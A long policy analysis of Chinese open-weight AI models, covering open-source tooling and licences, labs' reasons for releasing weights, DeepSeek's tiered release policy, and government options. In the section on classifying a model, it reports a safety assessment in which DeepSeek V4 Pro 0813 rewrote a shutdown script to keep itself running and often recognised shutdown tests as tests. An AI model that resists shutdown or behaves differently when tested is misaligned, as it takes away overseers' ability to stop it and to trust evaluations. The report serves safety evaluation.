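Baidu released its PaddlePaddle framework in 2016, and Huawei released MindSpore in 2020. Both are open source and do roughly the same job as PyTorch, but neither has displaced it. PaddlePaddle's score on OpenRank, which Ant Open Source uses to track how actively developers work together on projects, fell 41 percent between 2024 and 2025. Baidu renewed its investment in PaddlePaddle around then, according to Hugging Face. But Baidu's engineers also worked with the vLLM team so that Baidu's ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview would run on vLLM from the model's first day.

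Chinese alternatives have done better at other layers. Alibaba opened its model repository, ModelScope, in 2022, and mainland China has blocked Hugging Face since 2023. A vLLM user can switch from Hugging Face to ModelScope by changing one setting. Alibaba's engineers have also built their own serving engine, which they present in *RTP-LLM* (2026).

In the last week of February 2025, DeepSeek released some of the software behind its models, with a new batch each day. These included DeepGEMM and a program called DeepEP, which moves data between the chips that hold different parts of a mixture-of-experts model. DeepSeek also published its method for keeping chips busy during training, and a file system that feeds them data quickly. The licences let Western companies use all of this. But the code that ran on the chips was written for NVIDIA chips, which gave people another reason to buy them.

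Huawei's alternative to CUDA is CANN, the software that programs its Ascend AI chips. In August 2025 Huawei announced a "full open-source release" of CANN, according to China Daily's *Huawei open-sources chip software ecosystem* (2025). The next month, in *Ascend* (2025), Huawei promised to publish the kernels by the end of September and the core software in December. Version 8.5.0 also opened the runtime, drivers and development tools, according to Huawei's *Open Source Updates*.

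The licence is much less open than the announcements suggest. Huawei's *CANN Open Software License Agreement Version 2.0* lets people read and change the code, but they may use it only to develop software for systems with Huawei's AI chips. The Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source software doesn't allow a licence to tie code to one company's hardware. Huawei can also end the licence of anyone who files a lawsuit claiming that CANN infringes their patents. Programmers can learn more from CANN than from Nvidia's CUDA because Huawei publishes the source, but both companies use their licences to keep their software from helping competing chips.

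### Who writes the code

Ant Open Source's *Open Source LLM Development Landscape 2.0* (2025) attributes 37.4 percent of contributions to open-source language-model software to developers in the United States, 18.7 percent to those in China, and 6.5 percent to those in Germany, which ranked third. The figures cover more than 170 projects up to August 2025. Only about a third of the accounts listed an identifiable location, so the true shares could be quite different if Chinese developers are more or less likely than others to list one.

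China plays a larger part in the software that serves models. Ant Open Source found that about 33 percent of vLLM's contributors and 52 percent of SGLang's were based in China in 2025. Someone who fixed one typo counts as much as a lead developer in these figures. Even so, describing SGLang as simply an American project would be misleading.

China's contribution to open-source projects of all kinds grew more than tenfold between 2015 and 2024, according to Jiang's *China tops India, US and EU with growing pool of open-source developers*.

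Engineers from rival companies often work on the same program. After K3's release, a Huawei engineer helped write a report on making the model run faster in vLLM, together with people from NVIDIA, Red Hat and Inferact, a startup that vLLM's creators founded. Tencent and Ant Group have contributed kernels.

*Understanding Efficient LLM Serving* (Majidi, Morovati and colleagues, 2026) searched GitHub for Python programs that call any of five serving tools, excluding projects that were inactive, obscure or the work of one person. That left 1,821 projects using vLLM, 54 using SGLang, 45 using Shanghai AI Laboratory's LMDeploy and 15 using NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM.

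The search misses private code and anyone who starts a server with a command, as the Berlin company did. It is therefore a better guide to what open-source programmers build on than to what companies run. According to *Project Update*, a presentation by Smith, one of vLLM's main developers, vLLM runs on more than 500,000 graphics chips around the clock.

Chinese labs supply many of the models that this software runs but do less to maintain support for them. Lee and colleagues count 36 model designs from Chinese companies in llama.cpp, twice as many as from the big American technology companies. The developers of most model families contributed nothing to the llama.cpp code that runs their models. Tencent was the only Chinese company among the seven that did contribute, though American labs did little better. The llama.cpp team and volunteers did most of the work of supporting these models,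 which brought the labs many more users.

### What open-source software is worth

*The Value of Open Source Software* (Hoffmann, Nagle and Zhou, 2024) estimates what it would cost to rewrite from scratch the open-source packages that companies use. It identifies those packages using scans of the software inside companies and data on the technology behind websites.

To turn lines of code into labour, they used COCOMO II, an established formula for planning software projects. With its standard settings, the formula is:

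person-months = 2.94 × (thousands of lines of code)^1.0997

A package with 100,000 lines would take about 465 person-months to write, or nearly 39 years for one programmer. Multiplying the time for each package by programmers' pay and adding up the results gives $4.15 billion, the cost of writing every package once.

Hoffmann and colleagues then asked what companies would pay if open-source software didn't exist and each company had to write every package it used. If a thousand companies use a package, its cost counts a thousand times. This gives $8.8 trillion, and Willison (2025) quotes their conclusion that companies would need to spend 3.5 times as much on software as they do now. *The Supply and Demand Side Economic Value of Open Source Software* (2024) gives a range of $2.6 trillion to $13.2 trillion, mainly because programmers' pay varies between countries.

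The smaller figure is easier to defend. Open Path's *Questioning the Value of Open Source Software* criticises the larger one, arguing that if open-source software disappeared, companies would buy a package from a vendor, share the cost of writing it or do without, instead of each writing their own. The $8.8 trillion is about 2,100 times the cost of writing the code once, and almost all of it depends on the assumption that companies wouldn't share that cost.

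Neither figure is much help in weighing Western tools against Chinese models. Most of the software is unrelated to AI, and the same method would make open weights look enormously valuable too. DeepSeek put the chip rental for training V3 at $5.6 million, so if 10,000 companies each had to repeat that training, they would spend $56 billion.

### Do Western tools outweigh Chinese weights?

The argument that they do rests on three claims: that tools last longer than models, that they are harder to replace, and that their makers keep control of them.

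Software tools usually last longer than models. Interest in an open model typically fades within weeks, while PyTorch is almost ten years old and CUDA almost twenty. But serving software changes quickly. Hugging Face gradually abandoned its serving program, Text Generation Inference, as vLLM and SGLang overtook it. The median age of the language-model projects that Ant Open Source tracked in August 2025 was only 30 months. Other Western tools replaced most of those that fell out of use, so the West's position has outlasted most of the individual tools.

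How hard a tool is to replace depends on its layer. The Berlin company could switch from vLLM to SGLang in an afternoon, since both can run K3 and accept OpenAI's request format. Replacing PyTorch would be much harder because so many other programs call it.

A Chinese company can also fork any of the open tools, which means copying the code and developing it separately, but keeping up with the original is harder than copying it. vLLM's developers merged 1,918 changes in June 2026 alone and tested them on many kinds of chip, according to vLLM (2026). PyTorch Foundation's *Driving the Future of Open Source AI* reports that PyTorch's developers made 4,415 changes between April and June.

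DeepSeek built its serving software on an early fork of vLLM and changed it heavily to suit its own models. In April 2025 it said that the fork had drifted too far from the original to be useful to others, and that it didn't have the staff to maintain a large open-source project. It decided to contribute improvements to existing projects instead.

DeepSeek is a small company, though, and it could keep using vLLM. Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent could share the work of maintaining a national fork if China lost access to the original, and they could hire from the third of vLLM's contributors who already live in China. The fork would be expensive, but these companies seem easily able to afford it.

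The claim about control is weakest for the open tools. Their licences give anyone a lasting right to use the code, and Meta no longer governs PyTorch alone. In September 2026, Alibaba Cloud and Cambricon, a Chinese maker of AI chips, each received a seat on the PyTorch Foundation's governing board, according to the Linux Foundation's *Alibaba Cloud, Ant Group, Cambricon and Huawei Come Together in Shanghai* (2026). Huawei has been a member since 2023. The US government restricts exports to Huawei and Cambricon.

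Companies can steer an open project without owning it. By 2026 NVIDIA's engineers were writing roughly half of the changes to llama.cpp's Vulkan code, which is supposed to work on every company's chips, and some of those changes use features that only NVIDIA's chips have. The vLLM team, Inferact and Moonshot decided together which hosts could test K3 before its release.

Ant Group has made a broader version of this complaint, arguing in a report covered by the South China Morning Post that American companies open their tools to attract people to their closed models and hardware. Its example was NVIDIA's Dynamo, an open program that works with PyTorch and SGLang but runs best on NVIDIA chips. The argument fits NVIDIA well but fits vLLM less well, because vLLM's developers have put a great deal of work into running Chinese models and supporting Chinese chips.

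American law gives Washington little control over open tools either. The export rules don't apply to software published for anyone to obtain and pass on. This lets Huawei use PyTorch and contribute to it, despite being on a US trade blacklist since 2019. The government could try to narrow the exemption, but copies of the code are already all over the world. A federal appeals court also held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code.

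A board seat is easier to take away than the right to use open-source software. In October 2024 the Linux project removed about a dozen Russian programmers from its list of maintainers because of sanctions. They could still use and copy Linux, but lost their official roles in maintaining it. Alibaba and Cambricon could lose their board seats in the same way.

CUDA is different because NVIDIA owns the code and can change the licence for future versions. The US government can also pressure a single company far more easily than thousands of volunteers. The claim about control is therefore true of CUDA, but CUDA is closed, so it is hardly evidence of Western openness.

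After the United States blacklisted Huawei in 2019, the company could still put Android's open-source code on its phones, but it lost Google's own apps, including Maps and the Play store. Its phone sales outside China collapsed, and it spent years building a replacement. A Chinese AI company that lost access to NVIDIA's closed software would likewise keep the open-source PyTorch and vLLM, but it would have to move its models to CANN or another Chinese platform.

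## Why labs release weights or hold them back

Alibaba kept Qwen4-Max closed in November 2026, three months after publishing the weights of its previous flagship. Any other Chinese lab could do the same with its next model. Whether China keeps its lead in open weights depends on whether the labs' reasons for releasing models still apply once they have more customers, more chips and models closer to the frontier.

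### What a lab gains by giving a model away

Publishing weights costs a lab some revenue. A company that sells access to a model has to recover the cost of training it, while a rival host with the same weights only has to cover the cost of running it and can charge less. OpenAI would lose a great deal of revenue this way, while a startup with few paying customers abroad, as DeepSeek was in 2024, would lose little.

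In return, the newcomer gets attention. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) argues that the reception of DeepSeek's R1 showed Chinese startups how much an open release could help them find investors and staff. Baidu's burst of releases in the year R1 came out fits this. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had already given recruitment as a reason for releasing models openly in a 2024 interview. He also said that keeping a model closed protects a company only briefly.

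Other companies give models away to sell something that goes with them. NVIDIA profits when more people run models, because most of those people need its chips. Alibaba rents out servers and hopes companies building on Qwen will rent from Alibaba Cloud. Its plan is riskier than NVIDIA's because Qwen users can rent from Amazon instead. That risk may help explain why Alibaba now withholds the weights of its best model.

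Meinhardt and colleagues stress how much the Chinese labs' commercial strategies differ and doubt that all of them will work in the long run. Z.ai earns most of its money by installing models on customers' own computers, so its customers need the weights anyway. DeepSeek grew with a hedge fund's money and could put off trying to make a profit. Z.ai and MiniMax listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026 and now have shareholders to satisfy. MiniMax has since banned unlicensed commercial use of M2.7.

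The Chinese government's support has also mattered a lot, in Meinhardt and colleagues' view, but it isn't the only cause and may not continue.

*Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (2026), from the Indian think tank Takshashila Institution, lists five causes: cheap training, national prestige, a wish to undercut American labs, state-led funding and the promotion of Chinese cloud services. Cheap training and state funding explain how labs can afford to give models away, but not why they would want to. The think tank expects the openness to be fairly durable because it has several independent causes, but names consolidation of China's domestic market as one point at which the openness could end. That seems plausible, because a lab that closes its models while many others compete loses developers to them, whereas two or three surviving labs could all start charging.

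### Kimi K3 and the shortage of chips

Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and stopped taking new consumer subscriptions three days later. *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 suspends new subscriptions* (Liu and Zhang, 2026), a report in China's state-run Global Times, says that requests over two days had far exceeded the company's forecast and nearly filled its capacity. Moonshot reserved its computers for existing subscribers and promised to reopen subscriptions gradually. It uploaded the weights on 27 July, a day ahead of schedule, according to Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models*.

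Moonshot was already calling K3 the world's largest open-source model in a post on 17 July, two days before the pause, and it had published K2's weights a year earlier. So running out of chips that week wasn't why it released K3. But the shortage shows what a lab in Moonshot's position gains from open weights.

Suppose 250 customers want a model, each will pay $1, and the lab has enough chips to serve 100 of them. If the model is closed, the lab earns $100 and the other 150 customers go to a competitor. If the lab publishes the weights and hosts pay it a tenth of their takings, the hosts serve those 150 customers and the lab earns:

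100 + 0.1 × 150 = $115

Now give the lab enough chips for everyone. With a closed model it earns $250. With open weights, hosts might still win half the customers, and the lab would earn:

125 + 0.1 × 125 = $137.50

The fee and the split are invented, and the terms Moonshot agrees with large hosts are private. But for any modest fee, a lab makes money by releasing weights if it is short of chips and loses money otherwise. K3's licence, which requires large hosts to negotiate with Moonshot, suits a company that wants other firms to run its model on their computers and also wants a share of the income. If Chinese labs get many more chips, this reason for releasing weights will weaken.

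The example applies more to programmers than to consumers. A programmer turned away by Moonshot could soon buy access to K3 from another host, but someone who wanted the Kimi app had to wait or use a different app.

### Did American chip controls cause the openness?

Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, looked for a link between American restrictions and Chinese interest in open AI. Their main evidence comes from the code-sharing site GitHub. They counted forks, which are copies of a project that programmers make in their own accounts, in the weeks around four American policy events: the CHIPS Act of August 2022, which subsidised American chipmaking, and the export controls of October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024.

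They measured the change from the week before each event, separately for China and the United States. Weekly forks of language-model projects rose by 0.143 per project in the Chinese series and 0.012 in the American one:

0.143 − 0.012 = 0.131

That is about one extra fork per project every seven or eight weeks. Jin and colleagues made the same comparison for unrelated software and subtracted the result to remove anything that affected Chinese programming in general. They found the largest gaps around the export controls and describe the pattern as consistent with a shift toward open AI under pressure, though they don't claim to have proved a cause.

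Jin and colleagues assign forks to countries by time of day, which is a serious weakness. They count forks up to hour 17 as Chinese and later ones as American, so China gets 18 hours of the day and the United States gets six. GitHub records events in Universal Time. If they kept those times, forks made during the whole working day in London and the morning in New York count as Chinese, and a worldwide rise in interest would show up mostly in the Chinese series.

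Other events also overlap with the policy dates. DeepSeek released V3 on 26 December 2024, less than four weeks after that month's controls, and a popular new Chinese model is an obvious reason to copy language-model code. China's National Day holiday fell in the week before the controls of 7 October 2022, so Chinese activity was probably low before they were announced. Subtracting the figures for unrelated software should remove much of the holiday effect, but it can't remove V3's.

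Jin and colleagues also counted papers on ways to work with less computing power, such as compressing models or fine-tuning them more efficiently. After the 2022 controls, China's count in these areas grew relative to America's, as we would expect if chips were scarce. But they compare numbers of papers, not shares, and China's total output of AI research was also rising fast.

American patents often mention Llama, ChatGPT and Claude but hardly ever Qwen or DeepSeek, even though researchers at American companies mention the Chinese models in their papers. Jin and colleagues suspect that companies leave the names out of patents out of legal caution. Delay is another likely reason, because the US patent office normally publishes applications 18 months after filing and developers only began moving to Qwen in late 2024.

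Even perfect data on forks wouldn't explain why labs published weights, because forks only show what programmers copied. The timing of the labs' decisions suggests that R1 mattered more directly than the controls. Baidu and Moonshot became much more open in 2025, more than two years after the main controls but within months of R1. Beijing was promoting open-source software well before 2022, as Jin and colleagues acknowledge, and Meta had far more chips than any Chinese lab when it published Llama. The controls probably made open release more attractive to Chinese labs by leaving them short of computers, but the study doesn't show that the controls caused the labs to release weights.

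### Why the best American models stay closed

Meta once had the strongest reasons of any American lab to publish weights. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, set them out in an open letter in July 2024. Meta makes its money from advertising, so giving Llama away cost it few sales. Zuckerberg also did not want Meta to depend on another company's closed AI the way its apps depend on Apple's phones.

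Meta's Llama 4 disappointed many developers in April 2025. That July, Zuckerberg wrote that more powerful AI would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it released. In April 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark, a closed model, and said it hoped to open later versions. People can still download Llama, and Meta still publishes specialised models. These include SAM 3, which picks out objects in images and video, and a speech recogniser for more than 1,600 languages.

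Zuckerberg gave safety as the reason, but money may have mattered as much. Meta's capital spending reached about $72 billion in 2025, mostly on AI and the data centres it needs, and a company spending that much has more reason to want a product to sell. Outsiders can't easily tell the two motives apart because both are reasons to keep the best model closed.

The same is true of OpenAI and Anthropic. Both warn about the dangers of advanced AI and earn most of their revenue by selling access to it. Releasing a flagship model's weights would immediately let any cloud company sell access for less and let competitors study the model directly.

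OpenAI returned to open weights partly because of DeepSeek. Days after R1 came out, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on Reddit that the company had been on the wrong side of history on open source, but that not everyone there agreed. OpenAI published gpt-oss six months later. It can offer the model to customers who must keep data on their own machines, and the model is weak enough that most other customers still have a reason to pay for OpenAI's closed models. Similarly, Google offers Gemma for phones and laptops, which are too small to run the big Gemini models.

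Mistral is closer to Z.ai. It sells to European companies and governments that want to run AI on their own premises and value holding the weights. It kept Mistral Medium 3 closed in 2025, though, then released the weights of the larger Mistral Large 3 later that year.

Webster remarks that American companies keep even their older models closed. That is mostly right, though Elon Musk's xAI published the weights of Grok 2.5 in August 2025, after moving on to a newer model. Few others have done the same, probably because an old flagship model would still compete with the cheap models that labs sell today.

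### How DeepSeek decides

ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) describes DeepSeek's policy of 3 December 2026 as China's first frontier risk policy designed for open-weight release. The 12-page summary sets out a procedure for each new model.

DeepSeek approves a model's weights for release separately from approving the model for its own app and API. It can therefore approve a model for the app, where it controls the filters, but not for download.

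Evaluators then examine the model in four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control, where people can no longer reliably steer the model or shut it down. In each area, the policy requires them to determine what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available protections reduce the risk enough. If DeepSeek plans to publish the weights, the evaluators repeat the tests without the server's filters.

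Next, they compare the model with the strongest open-weight model and the leading closed models on sale. They assign the model a separate tier in each area, because a model with a mediocre overall score could still be the best at planning cyberattacks.

| Tier | Compared with existing models | Needed before DeepSeek publishes the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the best open-weight model | Routine assessment |
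| L2 | Equal to or above the best open-weight model, below the leading closed ones | Red-line analysis, protections that preferably survive a download, possibly a staged release, committee approval |
| L3 | Equal to or above the leading closed models | Red-line analysis that documents a margin of safety, committee approval |

DeepSeek's red lines are levels of risk it won't accept. If a model comes too close to one, the company can delay it, release a different version or remove the dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策 明确高风险模型开源红线* (2026).

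The committee has at least seven members, including a chair and two deputies. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026) reports that they come from management and from the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and may invite outside experts. DeepSeek requires the teams that test models to be independent of the teams that release them, but the committee itself combines testing and release interests because it includes both safety staff and product managers.

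### Classifying one model

DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 came out before the policy, but it is a good example because an outside organisation tested it in detail. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) compares the model with GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. DeepSeek commissioned the assessment from Concordia, a Chinese AI safety organisation, but agreed the fee in advance and had no say over the findings.

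Concordia found that V4 Pro 0813 had weaker dangerous capabilities than both the best open-weight models and the best closed models in every area it tested. Judged on capabilities, the model would be L1 in all four of the policy's areas, and DeepSeek could publish the weights without asking the committee.

In tests without filters, however, the model rewrote a shutdown script to keep itself running in 40 percent of relevant cases, compared with 12 percent when filters were on. It scored low on capability because it had limited ability to copy or improve itself, but it was fairly prone to resist shutdown. 刘 describes L1 as a comparison of capabilities, while another Chinese account describes it as a comparison of risk. If the tier depends on risk, a weaker model that resists shutdown more often than its rivals could land in L2. Concordia also found that the model often recognised shutdown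 tests as tests, so the 40 percent figure may not reflect its ordinary behaviour.

If Kimi K3 were still the best open model and GPT-5.6 Sol the best closed one, a successor that was better than K3 at cyberattacks but worse than Sol, and otherwise unchanged, would be L2 for cyberattacks and L1 in the other three areas. The committee would have to approve its release. If the successor matched Sol at cyberattacks, that alone would make it L3, and DeepSeek would need to document a margin of safety, remove some of the model's hacking skill or keep the weights private.

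A model's tier also depends on what other labs have released. If another lab first releases an open-weight model that is better at cyberattacks than the successor, the successor drops to L1. A good argument for this rule is that a release adds little danger when people can already download something worse. But if every lab followed it, the least careful lab's releases would determine what all the others could release.

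Outsiders would also find it hard to check DeepSeek's decisions. ChinaTechNews notes that the policy relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits, and that DeepSeek doesn't promise to publish its full analysis of safety margins. The model card, a public description that comes with each release, must at least give the reasons for publishing.

### What Beijing can do

At the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, the day after Moonshot unveiled K3, Xi Jinping called on countries to encourage "open source and openness". Some observers concluded that Beijing had committed to open weights.

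Webster disagrees. Openness was the first of four points in the speech, and the second was that AI must be secure and controllable. Xi closed with a call for better safeguards against loss of control. The phrase about open source comes from a 2017 national AI plan, which predates modern chatbots, so it was hardly a new promise about model weights. Webster concludes that Beijing wants both openness and control and hasn't decided how to balance them.

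Other evidence supports Webster's reading. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, notes that nine days before the speech, Reuters reported that the Commerce Ministry had met with Chinese labs to discuss limiting foreign access.

Beijing has several ways to stop a release. Officials can tell a company not to publish, and few Chinese companies would refuse. The government can also require export licences. In 2020, while Washington was trying to force the sale of TikTok, it did this for the kind of algorithm that recommends videos, and it could do the same for model weights. China's 2023 rules on generative AI are less useful because they cover services offered to the public in mainland China, not downloads abroad.

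Since Beijing could have stopped the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, Webster infers that officials didn't consider it an unacceptable risk. This is probably right, though officials might also have allowed the releases while still undecided.

Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will change the authorities' minds. They already monitor online speech closely, and running the most capable models at full capacity can take millions of dollars' worth of hardware. A cyberattack on Chinese interests seems more likely to change their minds, though American and British testers rated recent Chinese models well behind frontier American models in offensive cyber skills.

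If Beijing acts, it probably won't ban open weights altogether. The Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group, thinks China may adopt tiered rules, and Baker McKenzie's *Thought for the Week A Shifting AI Policy Landscape* describes a possible policy of keeping good-enough models open while restricting the most advanced. The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all* also predicts a mix of open and closed models. Alibaba already keeps its most advanced models closed while releasing others, apparently for commercial reasons, so such a rule might change less than it seems to. It would matter most to Moonshot, which still publishes its best model.

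### What Washington and Brussels can do

American policy has mostly favoured open models. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration told federal agencies to encourage open models, partly by helping researchers and startups get computing power. Jin and colleagues also mention the Department of Energy's Genesis Open Models Initiative, which supports open-weight models for scientific research.

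Washington came closest to controlling weights in January 2025, when the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required a licence to export the weights of the most powerful closed models. The rule exempted published weights and closed models weaker than the best open one, for much the same reason that DeepSeek's tiers depend on what people can already download. The Trump administration dropped the rule that May. According to Baker McKenzie, the government has since moved from voluntary to mandatory oversight of some AI models on national security grounds, using export controls and other rules.

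Kimi K3 reopened the argument over restricting open-weight models. AKE's *China* (2026), from a British risk consultancy, reports a debate in Washington over controls like those on advanced chips. These would be hard to apply to a Chinese model. An export licence requirement can stop an American company from sending weights abroad, but Moonshot doesn't need American permission to publish its own. The US government can instead limit the chips that Moonshot trains on or stop American companies from hosting the model. Hosting restrictions would have some effect because K3 needs so much hardware, but companies in other countries could still host it.

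Washington has more power over American labs, although a ban on publishing weights would probably face a court challenge on free-speech grounds. An article on the law and policy site Just Security argues that shutting down American open-weight development would be a mistake, since Chinese labs would continue theirs. This is a good argument against restricting models like gpt-oss, which are no stronger than what Chinese labs already publish. It is weaker for the most capable American models, because publishing their weights would give everyone abilities that no Chinese release yet provides.

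The European Union can set conditions for models on its market. Its AI Act exempts open models from some paperwork unless they are powerful enough to pose what the law calls systemic risk. The European Commission's guidelines don't treat a licence as open if it restricts use above a certain scale, so K3's licence would probably not qualify. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) compared the EU, the United States, China and Britain and found no shared standard for deciding when a lab should publish an advanced model.

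A government can stop a release only before the lab uploads the weights. Until Moonshot uploaded K3's weights on 27 July, Beijing could have kept them in China just by telling the company not to release them.

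## Whether open release gives a country an advantage

On 20 November 2026 the US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China reported on American companies that run Chinese AI models. The committees compare the models to network equipment from the Chinese company Huawei. Small American phone carriers bought that equipment because it was cheap and it worked, and Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to remove it.

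The argument for an advantage is that giving a model away wins users who come to depend on the country that made it, and that the country can then turn their dependence into money, political influence or military strength.

Download and derivative counts show that open release wins users, but it is harder to establish whether this gives the country an advantage. CNAS (2026) argues that wide adoption gives the Chinese Communist Party leverage "even when no one in Beijing lifts a finger". The House committees quote researchers at a Chinese state academy who want cheap exports to produce "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". That is good evidence that some people in China hope to create dependence, but it doesn't show whether they are succeeding.

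### The two loops

*Two Loops*, the March 2026 USCC paper by the analyst Ngor Luong, has the most detailed account of how wide use could give a country a lasting lead. Luong describes one feedback loop that runs through software and another through factories.

In the software loop, a lab publishes a model, other developers improve it, and the next lab starts from the improved version. Luong's examples are mostly Chinese companies building on each other's work. DeepSeek trained a Qwen model on R1's outputs and said the result beat OpenAI's o1-mini. ByteDance fine-tuned another Qwen model to caption videos, and in late 2025 the resulting model was the most downloaded on Hugging Face among those with more than 3 billion weights. Using Epoch AI's data, Luong counts 337 Chinese open models by 2025, up from 32 in 2022, and 622 American ones, up from 213.

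Chinese labs evidently save one another a lot of work by releasing their models openly, but nothing stops labs elsewhere from benefiting too. Alibaba can't see what people type into a downloaded copy of Qwen, and when someone publishes an improved version, Google can study it as easily as Alibaba can. American labs have already picked up some of DeepSeek's training methods this way.

Luong also cites a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz who estimated that 80 percent of US startups build on Chinese models. The partner, Martin Casado, has explained that he meant 80 percent of the startups that use open models, and that only 20 to 30 percent of startups do. The share of all startups is then much smaller:

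0.8 × 20 to 30 percent = 16 to 24 percent

In the factory loop, a manufacturer deploys a small model, collects data from its use, and uses the data to build a better model. China has an enormous number of factories where this can happen, and the government encourages it. Companies there can list data as an asset on their balance sheets. Luong describes a factory in Guangdong where AI inspects images from high-definition cameras. Equipment repair rates fell by 20 percent, which saves the factory about $140,000 a year.

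American export controls probably can't do much about this loop, since small models run on modest chips. But the Guangdong example shows only that AI saved a factory money. It doesn't show the other half of the loop, in which the factory's data improves someone's model. Luong also cites Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, who wrote in 2025 that China's good data were "fragmented and scattered".

The factory loop also doesn't depend much on publishing the weights. Chinese factories could produce the same data with a model that Alibaba licensed only to them, and a German carmaker can download Qwen without sharing its data.

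American companies are still far ahead in finished products. Luong reports that ChatGPT's website had 5.7 billion visits in December 2025, while DeepSeek's had 451 million. These figures exclude people who run downloaded models, but they cover the chatbots that companies can most easily charge for.

### Does use lead to dependence?

The share of new language-model derivatives built on Meta's Llama fell from nearly half in autumn 2024 to 15 percent by August 2025, according to Interconnects' *Towards American Truly Open Models*. Such a fast decline suggests that building on an American model doesn't tie developers to America. But these figures cover new projects, and a company with a finished product has more to lose by switching.

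DoorDash, the food delivery company, gave the House committees an estimate of how long it would take to replace its Chinese models. It had deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). It said it could drop most of its uses almost immediately, but that replacing one model inside a larger system could take six months. Six months is a significant amount of time for one system, but far less than the years it has taken to remove Huawei's equipment.

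The comparison with Huawei has another weakness. A phone carrier depends on the manufacturer for spare parts and software updates, but a company that has Qwen's weights needs nothing more from Alibaba to run the model, and the Chinese government cannot switch it off.

The House committees reply that a radio on a tower is at least easy to find. Developers can rename and retrain a model until its buyers cannot tell where it came from. Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, sold its Composer 2 model under its own name, and the public learned that it was built on a Moonshot model only when an independent developer worked it out. This is a good argument for the committees' proposed "AI bill of materials", which would make sellers list the models inside a product. But once a company knows it is running a Chinese model, it can replace it much as it would any other.

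Users depend on Chinese labs for the next model. The committees cite stricter licences for large customers and reports that Beijing has considered limiting foreign access to the best models. If Chinese labs stopped publishing, people who need the strongest open model would be worse off, because the best American one is much weaker than Kimi K3.1 Pro. But users of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash would hardly notice, because they could switch to Inkling 2 Small, which is similar.

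So China's leverage over these users is about as large as the lead its best open models have over everyone else's. The committees say America has no open alternative at the price and performance customers want, but by November 2026 that was true mainly for the most capable models.

### Who earns the money

Airbnb's customised Qwen models handle roughly 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), the models run on an American provider's computers, and neither Airbnb nor DoorDash has paid a Chinese developer anything.

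Suppose a retailer pays an American cloud company $1 million a year to run a Chinese model. The cloud company spends $450,000 of this on chips and $250,000 on electricity, buildings and staff. The table compares two licences, one like MIT and one that gives the lab a tenth of the cloud company's revenue. The last column shows what happens if the retailer buys from the lab instead, assuming the lab has the same running costs as the cloud company. All the amounts are invented.

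| | American cloud, MIT licence | American cloud, 10 percent fee | Chinese lab's own service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | $450,000 | $450,000 | $450,000 |
| Electricity, buildings and staff | $250,000 | $250,000 | $250,000 |
| Left for the American cloud | $300,000 | $200,000 | $0 |
| Left for the Chinese lab | $0 | $100,000 | $300,000 |

Under the MIT licence, the lab that paid to train the model earns nothing, while the American cloud company makes $300,000 and NVIDIA probably sells the chips. Even with the fee, the cloud company keeps twice as much as the lab. Osaji (2026) argues in *China Is Running a Different AI Race* that China has had to work on making downloadable models cheaper to train because they are so hard to earn money from.

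The table leaves out the company that lost the sale. If the retailer would otherwise have paid an American lab $3 million for a closed model, it saves $2 million and the lab loses $3 million in revenue. Chinese open weights can therefore hurt American labs without earning China any money. A government that wanted to weaken a rival's industry might accept that, but someone would have to keep paying for the training. The House committees say that leading Chinese developers already make heavy losses and get by with help from state funds and subsidised computing.

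If open weights won completely, any host could sell the best model for little more than it costs to run, and no lab could earn back the cost of training the next one. Governments or chipmakers could pay instead, but they would then decide which models to build. This funding problem is a serious objection to open weights at the frontier, where training costs the most. It matters much less for small models, which a company like Alibaba can afford to give away as advertising.

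### A public good for poorer countries

Chinese officials describe open weights as a public good rather than a way to gain leverage. *Can China win over the world with open-weight AI models?* (Lim and Wen, 2026) reports that Xi Jinping promised in July 2026 to provide AI as an "international public good" and warned that unequal access could create "new historical injustices". On this account, open weights give everyone cheap access to a technology that closed models would leave in the hands of a few companies and countries.

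China has also offered practical help. According to Guangming Online, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to create a World AI Cooperation Organization. China also promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years, and promised cooperation centres with groups such as the African Union and the Arab League.

The models themselves are quite valuable to a poor country. A university can run a small Qwen model on one ordinary graphics card without paying anyone for the model, and Qwen3 handles 119 languages. The largest models are also free to download, but they are expensive to run. A company would probably use sixteen H200 chips for Kimi K3.1 Pro, and renting them at $3 an hour per chip would cost about $420,000 a year.

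Releasing models openly can still bring a country influence. Lim and Wen describe a contest between China and Pax Silica, an American-led coalition on chips, AI and critical minerals, over whose technology the world uses and who gains leverage over the countries that rely on it. Chinese state media often cite Singapore and Malaysia as successes, but China does not appear to have gained much leverage over either so far.

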